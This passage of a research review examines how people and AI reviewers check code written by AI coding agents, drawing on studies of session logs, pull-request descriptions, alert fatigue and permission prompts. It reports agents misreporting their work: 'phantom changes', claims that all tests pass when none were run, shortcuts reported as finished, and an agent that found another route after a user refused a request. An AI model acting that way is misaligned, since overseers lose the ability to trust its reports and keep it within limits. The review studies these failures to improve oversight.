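Across the six combinations, reviewers with the map covered a total of 574 reference comments, compared with 428 for those with the diff alone, while writing only slightly more comments (1,994 compared with 1,945). Luo and colleagues did not judge whether the remaining comments were correct, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the diff-only reviewers did not get the task description, whereas everyone who used the log could read it there. Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the user had asked for, which a human reviewer usually knows anyway. Nearly 99% of the questions in the maps cited something other than the user's request, so the maps did draw on the rest of the log, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from that other material.

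An ordinary review of the diff was also still useful alongside the log. For GPT-5.5's code in one of the tools, the map and the diff-only review both covered 71 reference comments. The map alone covered another 58, and the diff-only review alone covered another 28. Some of that difference is probably random variation between runs, but it is a reason for reviewers not to rely only on the log when choosing what to look at.

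The map helped least with code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, raising recall by about 2 or 3 percentage points, compared with 8 to 12 for the other two models' code. The reviewer was also GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have been more likely to accept the assumptions behind that code. Another possible explanation is that a stronger coding model leaves fewer clues in the log when it makes a mistake. If so, logs could become less useful to reviewers as agents improve.

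### When the log is no help

Guo and colleagues got a less encouraging result from the full log. They asked six AI models to review changes made by a GPT-5.4 agent and accept each change, reject it or answer "uncertain". All six models were from an earlier or smaller class than GPT-5.4. Official tests had already shown which changes were correct. Of the 154 GPT-5.4 runs, 101 produced a defective result, and in 76 of those the agent left out something the task required.

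A reviewer can catch every defect by rejecting everything, so Guo and colleagues also counted how often each model rejected a good change. All six models balanced catching defects against accepting good changes better with some other input than with the full log. One mid-sized model caught only 17% of the omissions when it had the full log. The diff alone was no better for this kind of error. The smallest model accepted all nine omissions in a sample of 32 runs, because a diff does not mark where code is missing.

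The same models did far better when the researchers told them what was missing. For 15 test cases, the researchers deleted one branch from a correct solution, so that the code still ran but no longer handled some situation. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these defects from organised notes on the change, and all of them when the researchers added a note naming the missing part. The smallest model went from 7% to 100%. An empty section in the same format did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the note's content. For the retry change, such a note might read "no test covers a bank that charges twice".

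The researchers could write a perfect note because they had deleted the code themselves. On the sample of 32 real runs, software organised the evidence and suggested possible gaps without checking them. GPT-4.1 then caught 91% of the defects but also rejected 86% of the good changes. A short record drawn from a log could also lead reviewers to reject good changes if it raised unchecked doubts. When GPT-4.1 instead received the results of the official tests, it judged all 122 of the remaining runs correctly. Those tests exist only because the runs came from a benchmark, and a team reviewing new work would not have them.

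The two studies used different reviewers and different measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Probably the most important difference is that Luo's reviewers could run code, while Guo's could only read. In the cattrs case, reading the log led to a question that a quick experiment answered. A reviewer who can only read has to decide whether to believe the agent. Even running code wouldn't fully settle the payment question, because the answer depends on what the bank does.

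People might not gain as much from the log as these AI reviewers did. The AI reviewers finished in a few minutes, while a person would have to fit reading the log into a fixed working day. Human reviewers may already know how the bank treats repeated requests, but they are also likely to skim a long log or trust it because it looks thorough.

### Two planned experiments with human reviewers

Treude and Baltes, who found no document that had tested session records on reviewers, plan to do so themselves. Developers will review agents' changes under four conditions:

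- the diff alone;
- the diff and the prompt that produced it;
- the diff and a short summary of the reasons for the change;
- the diff and the full session record.

One group will get the prompt without the rest of the record, so this design can separate the value of knowing the task from the value of the log, which the experiment by Luo and colleagues could not do. It will also show whether a full record is worth the time reviewers spend on it.

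Estes and colleagues plan to compare three conditions: the diff alone, the raw log, and short evidence taken from the log. Their main measure will be how often reviewers approve incorrect changes. They will also record review time, how well reviewers understand the change, and whether reviewers are more confident when they are right. The confidence measure would reveal any false confidence like that observed by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Estes and colleagues also intend to give several AI models the same materials and compare the models' decisions with people's. A further study would examine whether reviewers with different attitudes to risk use the evidence differently.

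Neither team appears to have published results by early December 2026. Their results will depend a lot on which defects they include. The log might well help someone reviewing the payment change, because the agent wrote down its assumption. It would probably help much less with a defect like the one in Django, where the agent seems never to have considered the number 1.

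## How can a short record stay true to what the agent did?

Both planned experiments will give some reviewers a short record instead of the full log. The agent is the easiest choice to write this record because it already writes a description for every pull request. Most of these descriptions seem to match the code, but they leave out nearly all of what the agent did to produce it, and some describe work the agent never did. Software that extracts the record from the log can avoid some of these errors, but it cannot check whether the agent's beliefs were true.

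### What agents' descriptions get wrong

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. It scored each pull request from 0 to 1 on whether the description's length suited the amount of code, whether the agent had edited the kinds of file the description mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. It classed the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as highly inconsistent.

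The true share could well be higher, because the score caught only 55% of the mismatches in a sample of 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand. About a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot.

The researchers then classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that were missing from the code, which they call "phantom changes". Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text.

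Projects accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions, but some of these pull requests were probably just unfinished, and a reviewer would refuse an empty diff whatever its description claimed. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the diff is not empty, and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

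The payment service's retry change would pass this kind of test because its description matches its diff. The agent's assumption that the bank ignores repeated requests appears in neither, so only comparing the description with the log could reveal it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the action logs from 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. On average, the report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. A low percentage is expected because a short report has to leave out most of the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a typical report could cover at most about 7%.

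More worryingly, an incomplete report is only a weak sign of trouble. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than in other sessions.

Some reports also claimed results that the log did not support. One said "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched through the test files and never run them. Another said that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload command. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it can't identify particular false statements. But an agent that planned to read the bank's documentation and then skipped it might well write a report that suggests it had read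 it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the error. Overstated success was the most common category, at 69.3%. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to create the tables. The cases include only errors that users noticed, so they don't show how often reports are wrong.

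Blatant misreporting may be rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and coding tool on small tasks with a tempting shortcut. In 12 attempts, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The agents differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did. An agent's summary can therefore repeat the user's mistake as well as the agent's own.

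Better formatting is unlikely to solve these problems. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers tended to respond faster to pull requests with more structured descriptions. Codex, the only one of five agents that often used headings and lists, had the highest merge rate (82.6%, compared with 43.0% for Copilot). But the agents also differed in their tasks and in how much code they changed. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within about 72 seconds, too little time for a careful review, so many users had probably decided beforehand. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and drew the largest share of negative comments, yet projects merged 65% of its changes. The study did not measure whether reviewers caught errors.

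### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation helps a reviewer if checking it takes less work than judging the change without it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five experiments and 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and it crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

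The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions (an estimated difference of 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76). The route saves little effort on a small maze, which is easy to solve without help, but a large maze takes much longer to solve than to check.

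The form of the explanation also mattered. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because participants had to trace them through the maze. The 15 people whose display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall accepted no wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A simple model shows how this applies to code review. Let *R* be the minutes a reviewer needs to check a point without the explanation, *V* the minutes needed with it, and *S* the most time the reviewer would spend to rule out a mistake. The explanation turns a skipped check into a completed one when:

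V < S < R

For the retry change, a reviewer would have to read the log for about two hours to find the assumption. Suppose the reviewer would spend up to half an hour to rule out a double charge, and asking a colleague who knows the bank takes ten minutes. The reviewer would not read the log, but if a short record pointed out the assumption, they would ask the colleague. A long, well-written account of how the retry function works would not prompt them to ask, because they would still have to find the assumption themselves.

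*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this explains why most experiments with AI explanations have been disappointing. Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of whether a person with an AI's help and explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five found such an improvement. Of the other 24, only three did, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores improved too, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, but the pattern fits the maze results.

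An explanation may also settle a question in only one direction. If a proposed route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, the log can show that the agent never checked how the bank treats repeated requests, but not whether the bank would charge twice.

Fok and Weld also distinguish verifiable explanations, which let people check the AI's answer, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the AI reached it. For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important. The agent's remark about the bank may faithfully explain why it thought five attempts were safe, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the remark is true. A faithful account is more useful to an investigator trying to learn why the agent made a mistake.

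### Do explanations make people too trusting?

Fluent summaries may persuade reviewers to accept bad changes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from a fictional AI. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
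|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

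People opened the sources only 22% to 28% of the time, and links can reassure readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. Even randomly chosen citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any.

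Neither experiment involved code, and a reviewer responsible for a payment system has more reason to open a link than someone answering trivia questions for a few dollars. Still, the objection is a good argument against adding a persuasive account of the agent's work. It also means a summary should state any important doubt in its own text, so that a reviewer who opens no links will still see it.

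### Extracting a summary from the log

Estes and colleagues propose software that builds the summary from recorded events and doesn't rely on the agent's description. It would work in five steps:

1. Split the log into messages, tool calls and results.
2. Number every step so that the summary can refer to it.
3. Classify the steps as file views, searches, commands, edits, reversed edits, test runs or the final message. For commands and tests, also store which tests failed and the exit code, a number that usually shows whether a program succeeded.
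4. Apply a rule for each thing reviewers need to know. The rule for test evidence, for example, collects the checks that ran after the last edit, notes who wrote them, and looks for any that the agent altered between runs.
5. Cite the log step behind every item, and confirm that the step exists and contains the quoted text.

Suppose the retry log has 74 steps. The rules might pick out these six:

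| Step | What happened | How the summary can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The agent ran the 38 existing tests, and all passed | It had seen no test fail before its first edit |
| 47 | It wrote that the bank ignores repeats with the same payment number | This is the agent's explanation, not an observed result |
| 52 | It added six tests | The agent wrote these tests itself |
| 68 | It edited the retry function for the last time | Earlier test runs don't cover the final code |
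| 71 | It ran all 44 tests, and all passed | This is an observed result for the final code |
| 74 | It reported that all tests pass | Step 71 supports this claim |

The most useful part of the method is separating the agent's claims from observed results. Steps 47 and 71 both appear as text in the log, but the agent wrote step 47 and a test program produced step 71. Noting who wrote the tests also matters, because an agent that believes the bank ignores repeats is unlikely to write a test in which the bank charges twice.

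Fixed rules work well for events such as edits and test runs, but badly for picking claims out of ordinary prose. Estes and colleagues suggest that a small language model could find the claims before the software compares them with the log. Letting a model decide whether the claims are true would be riskier. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of their model's verdicts by hand. The model had marked 67% of the claims as supported by the log, but they found support for only 36%.

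In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe a working system with a similar division. Fixed rules preserve the log's messages, commands and results. A language model then groups them into stages of work and links each of the agent's claims to the actions and checks that seem to support it. A reviewer can start from the claim "all tests pass" and follow the links back to the test run. They warn that these links are an interpretation, so the display also includes the original records. They demonstrate the system on two examples but do not test whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

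### What extraction cannot verify

A correct citation proves only that the quoted words appear in the log. An extractor could quote the false report by Wisp's agent word for word. Labeling the quote "agent's explanation" would alert the reader, but somebody would still have to compare the report with the command.

The log also can't show whether the tests were good enough. If the agent had never written down its assumption, the software would have had nothing to quote. Even with step 47 in the log, the rules could not identify it as more important than the agent's other remarks. The software could search for any step that opened the bank's documentation, but only if a person or a model had specified that search.

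As with saved session logs, the software would have to remove passwords and other private data before it posts a summary to the pull request.

### An evidence summary for the retry change

A summary for the payment reviewer could look like this, with each step number linking to the log:

| Line | Text | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve version 9f4c2e7, which raises payment attempts from three to five and lengthens the waits between them? | Engineer |
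| Risk | A customer could pay twice if the bank treats a repeated request as a new payment. | Engineer |
| Not checked | The agent assumed that the bank ignores repeats with the same payment number (step 47). No logged step tests this or opens the bank's documentation. | Software, after the engineer picks the assumption |
| Checked | After the last edit (step 68), all 38 existing project tests and 6 new tests by the agent passed (step 71). None imitates a bank that charges twice. | Software; the engineer adds the last sentence |
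| Accountable | J. Novak set the task, read the diff and will maintain the code. Novak has not confirmed how the bank treats repeats. | Engineer |

The first two columns come to just under 120 words, which take about half a minute to read.

The decision and the risk come first because a clear statement of intent and constraints was the most popular item in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. Naming the risk may also persuade the reviewer that a check is worth the time, as the larger bonus did in the maze experiment, although a warning may have less effect than money. The version number shows which code the tests covered. If the agent edits the change again, the software has to rebuild the summary.

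The "Not checked" line saves the reviewer the most work because it replaces a two-hour search with one question for somebody who knows the bank. In the maze experiment, people stopped accepting wrong suggestions when the display made the error obvious, and the AI reviewers that Guo and colleagues tested caught far more defects when a note named the missing part. The "Not checked" line comes before the test results so that 44 passes don't reassure the reviewer too early, as the green ticks may have reassured participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

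The "Checked" line lists which tests ran and when, because agents sometimes report passing tests that they never ran. It also records who wrote the tests and what they don't cover. The "Accountable" line adds information that can't come from the log. About a third of the respondents in Rahman's survey wanted somebody to state that they could explain and maintain an AI-written change. Novak's admission about the bank is just as useful, because it lets the reviewer know that the question is still open.

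The summary links to log steps because Kim and Vaughan found that sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers. The most effective format that Luo and colleagues gave their AI reviewers also cited log steps. The summary has only three links, each to a step the reviewer might want to see, because extra links could make it look more reliable without leading to more checks. It also doesn't explain how the agent solved the problem, since explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The reason for choosing five attempts can go in the commit message, where a maintainer will look for it.

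Nobody has tested this format with reviewers. The length comes from a rough budget of reading time, and the order of the lines is a guess based on experiments with mazes, web tasks and AI reviewers. The experiment that Estes and colleagues are planning should show whether extracted evidence leads people to approve fewer faulty changes, but it may not show which lines make the difference.

The engineer's part is another weak point. Novak has to recognise that step 47 matters and be willing to admit that nobody has checked it. An engineer in a hurry could leave the line blank, and a reviewer might take the blank to mean that everything was checked.

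Reviewers might also read the summary instead of the diff and miss faults the summary leaves out. Too many unconfirmed doubts could lead them to reject sound changes, as GPT-4.1 did. If every change had a "Not checked" line, and most of these lines were about harmless details, reviewers might soon stop reading them.

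## Why do people stop reading alerts and approval requests?

Hospitals offer the best-measured case of people ignoring short warnings. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software compares the order with the patient's record and may interrupt with an alert, for example about an allergy. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

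Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to go ahead. But some overrides have led to serious harm, and alert fatigue is the usual explanation. Alert fatigue has at least two causes, false alarms and repetition. People also miss dangers because the dangers are rare, or because they expect an automated system to have caught them.

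### False alarms

People learn how often a warning is right and respond accordingly. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may act on alerts about as often as doing so has helped. If one alert in twenty is useful, ignoring most of them saves time, but the clinician can't tell which one is useful without reading them all.

In one before-and-after study that they cite, a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Pharmacists may have started to take the remaining alerts more seriously, but the rate could have fallen this much even if their behavior hadn't changed. For example, if they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts, removing 500 that they always overrode would leave 430 overrides in 500 alerts, which is also 86%.

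Google had similar trouble with static analysis, which looks for likely errors in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to get developers to use a tool called FindBugs routinely. The first was a dashboard, which few developers opened. The second was a company-wide effort in 2009, in which engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings but fixed only 640, because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. The third was to post warnings as comments during code review, but developers lost confidence in the tool because too many of the comments were no use to them.

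Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer does nothing useful after seeing it, even if the warning is correct. For example, one check correctly reported that developers were passing too many values to a text-formatting function, but about once a week somebody complained that it was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message to include which placeholder the function accepted.

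Google's later system has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons next to each warning. If an analyser's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%, the team switches it off until its authors improve it. By January 2018, developers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

### How many flags are right?

Warnings about rare problems can hardly ever be that reliable. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, so reviewers see 9 correct flags and 99 false ones. Only one flag in twelve is right. In general:

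share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of changes that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful changes that the tool catches, and *f* is the share of harmless changes that it wrongly flags. In the table, *p* stays at 1% and *c* at 90%, and each flagged change is assumed to take 40 minutes to read, like the payment service's retry change.

| Harmless changes wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Reading time |
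|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 72 hours |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 7 hours |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes nearly half of the flags correct. But Google expects developers to find at least 90% of the warnings shown in code review useful. To meet that standard, this tool could flag only one in a thousand harmless changes.

A tool can often raise fewer false alarms if it misses more real problems, and this can be a good trade. If 108 flags wear reviewers down so much that they properly check only half, they will find four or five of the ten harmful changes. A stricter tool that caught only seven, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would raise 17 flags, and reviewers who checked them all would find all seven.

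Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that decides whether the company's coding agent may carry out an action. The fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which rechecks the blocked actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% in a test of 52 real cases. If 1% of all actions were dangerous, about 10% of the actions blocked by the first stage alone would be dangerous, compared with about two-thirds of those blocked by the two stages together.

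### Repetition

Habituation means responding less to something after seeing it many times, and it can happen even when every warning is accurate. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard of alerts that invited doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and about 35% after 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues looked for the same decline in their own data on 112 clinicians and about 1.6 million alerts. They followed six newly introduced reminders about recommended care. Only the flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a fall, and they suspect this was because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, but it evidently doesn't affect every alert.

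The number of alerts per visit and the share of repeats mattered much more. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These are correlations, and clinicians who received many alerts may have differed in other ways.

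Clinicians probably learned nothing new from many of the repeated reminders. Those who overrode a reminder the first time overrode it later in 87.9% of cases, compared with 51.9% for those who first accepted it. The clinicians who kept overriding may have already made up their minds and seen no reason to reconsider. A payment team would create the same problem if it kept the "Not checked" line about the bank on every change after a colleague had settled the question.

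### Rare dangers

Reviewers can also miss a danger because they rarely encounter one. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in a 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, making targets rarer was enough to raise the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

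The effect also seems to occur among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine screening of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because nobody's treatment depended on the laboratory readings.

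People seem to become less willing to report targets when targets are rare, but no worse at recognising them. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence before reporting a rare target. The average shift was 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly.

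Being harder to convince can be sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes low, a reviewer should report a fault only when what they see is at least this many times likelier with a fault than without one:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1% of changes are harmful, and missing one is as bad as questioning a harmless change, a reviewer should question a change only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one. If missing a double charge is 99 times as bad as asking a colleague an unnecessary question, that threshold drops to 1. Reviewers who are used to harmless changes may keep the high threshold when the stakes are much higher, which is a reason to state the risk at the top of an evidence summary.

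Reviewers who often find common faults may still miss rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This problem is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was inserting short periods in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right, but it also caused more false alarms. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their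 last answer. A short delay between approval and merging would give reviewers a similar chance to correct themselves, though nobody seems to have tested this on code.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. In the first flag example, one of the 892 unflagged changes is harmful, and a reviewer who assumes unflagged changes are safe will miss it.

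*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on trust in AI in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Higher stakes can make people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, as the larger bonus did in the maze experiments.

False alarms make people trust a system too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. If a flag improves, reviewers might check the flagged changes more carefully, but they might also trust the system too much and pay less attention to the rest.

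### Permission requests

A coding agent may ask a person for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. As a warning, this request is even less informative than a bad flag, because it appears whether or not the action is dangerous. If 10 of 1,000 actions were harmful, the person would see 1,000 requests, 990 of them for harmless actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything it puts in front of them, although plans may need more changes than commands do.

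Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission request. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

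The decline may reflect habituation, but testers may also have learned from experience to expect safe requests, because the earlier ones had presumably been harmless. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Testers were also working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with its automated check. But even if people working on their own projects did three times better than 13.6%, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

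Some requests are hard to judge no matter how carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any commands.

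People who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about permissions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

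*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more. Refusing may not stop the agent. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another way of doing the task, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting their limits.

### Which remedies work?

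Removing requests is the simplest remedy. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can damage, so the agent can act inside it without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. Fewer requests save time, but the sandbox protects people only if somebody has set it up correctly.

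There is less evidence that people read the remaining warnings more carefully. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts unread. Their hospital then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and what physicians prescribed didn't change significantly. The removed alerts evidently had little effect, but removing them didn't visibly make the others more effective.

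Ranking alerts by severity has better support. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders outright. The other made no such distinction.

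| Alerts that clinicians complied with | Ranked by severity | Not ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% mostly shows that the block worked. The moderately severe alerts are a better test of ranking, and compliance with them was almost three times as high where alerts were ranked. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and a July 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes the evidence for tiered alerts and other remedies as coming from single-site studies. A software team could still use tiers by blocking a merge until somebody answers the question about double charges and listing minor doubts as optional reading.

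Warnings also seem to work better when people can act on them immediately. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Developers at Google thought 74% of the problems shown while they compiled their code were real, compared with 21% of those shown in code that had already been accepted. Part of that gap exists because tests and reviewers have already caught the worst errors in accepted code.

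A well-chosen interruption can change decisions. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, an alert about treating sinusitis first ran silently, then began to interrupt clinicians. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and clinicians typically took seven seconds to respond to it. The study didn't test a visible alert that clinicians could ignore, so it doesn't show how much the interruption itself contributed.

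### From alerts to code review

An alert warns of a possible danger and calls for a quick decision. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 alerts, or roughly five seconds on each. Reviewing the retry change, by contrast, takes about 40 minutes, and nothing in the diff prompts the reviewer to consider double charges. Research on alerts therefore applies best to the short signals around a review, such as permission requests, risk flags, authorship labels and the "Not checked" line. Fewer and better signals might lead a reviewer to ask the right question, but they wouldn't make 200 lines easier to read.

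The research on rare targets is closer to code review, because radiologists also search without a prompt and decide when to stop. But a tumour is visible in the image, whereas the fault in the retry function depends on how a bank behaves. Caruso and colleagues also found that rarity had a larger effect when people were told after each answer whether it was right. Code reviewers seldom find out so quickly, so laboratory results may overstate how much rarity affects them.

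*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for fatigue in code review among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything.

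Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But better code from the agents could also explain the change, since reviewers would have had fewer faults to comment on and good reason to approve more of it. Reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in agents. Reviewers who also assigned the tasks may still have got better at writing instructions, which could have improved the code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not tell whether the additional approvals were mistakes. Planting known faults among the changes, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers, would show whether reviewers approve faulty code.

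## Which changes should a person read, and which can machines check?

Teams whose reviewers can read only a fraction of incoming changes have responded in four main ways:

- **Route by risk.** People read the changes most likely to do serious harm, and software checks and merges many of the others. Meta does this, and Houck, who studies developer productivity, broadly approves.
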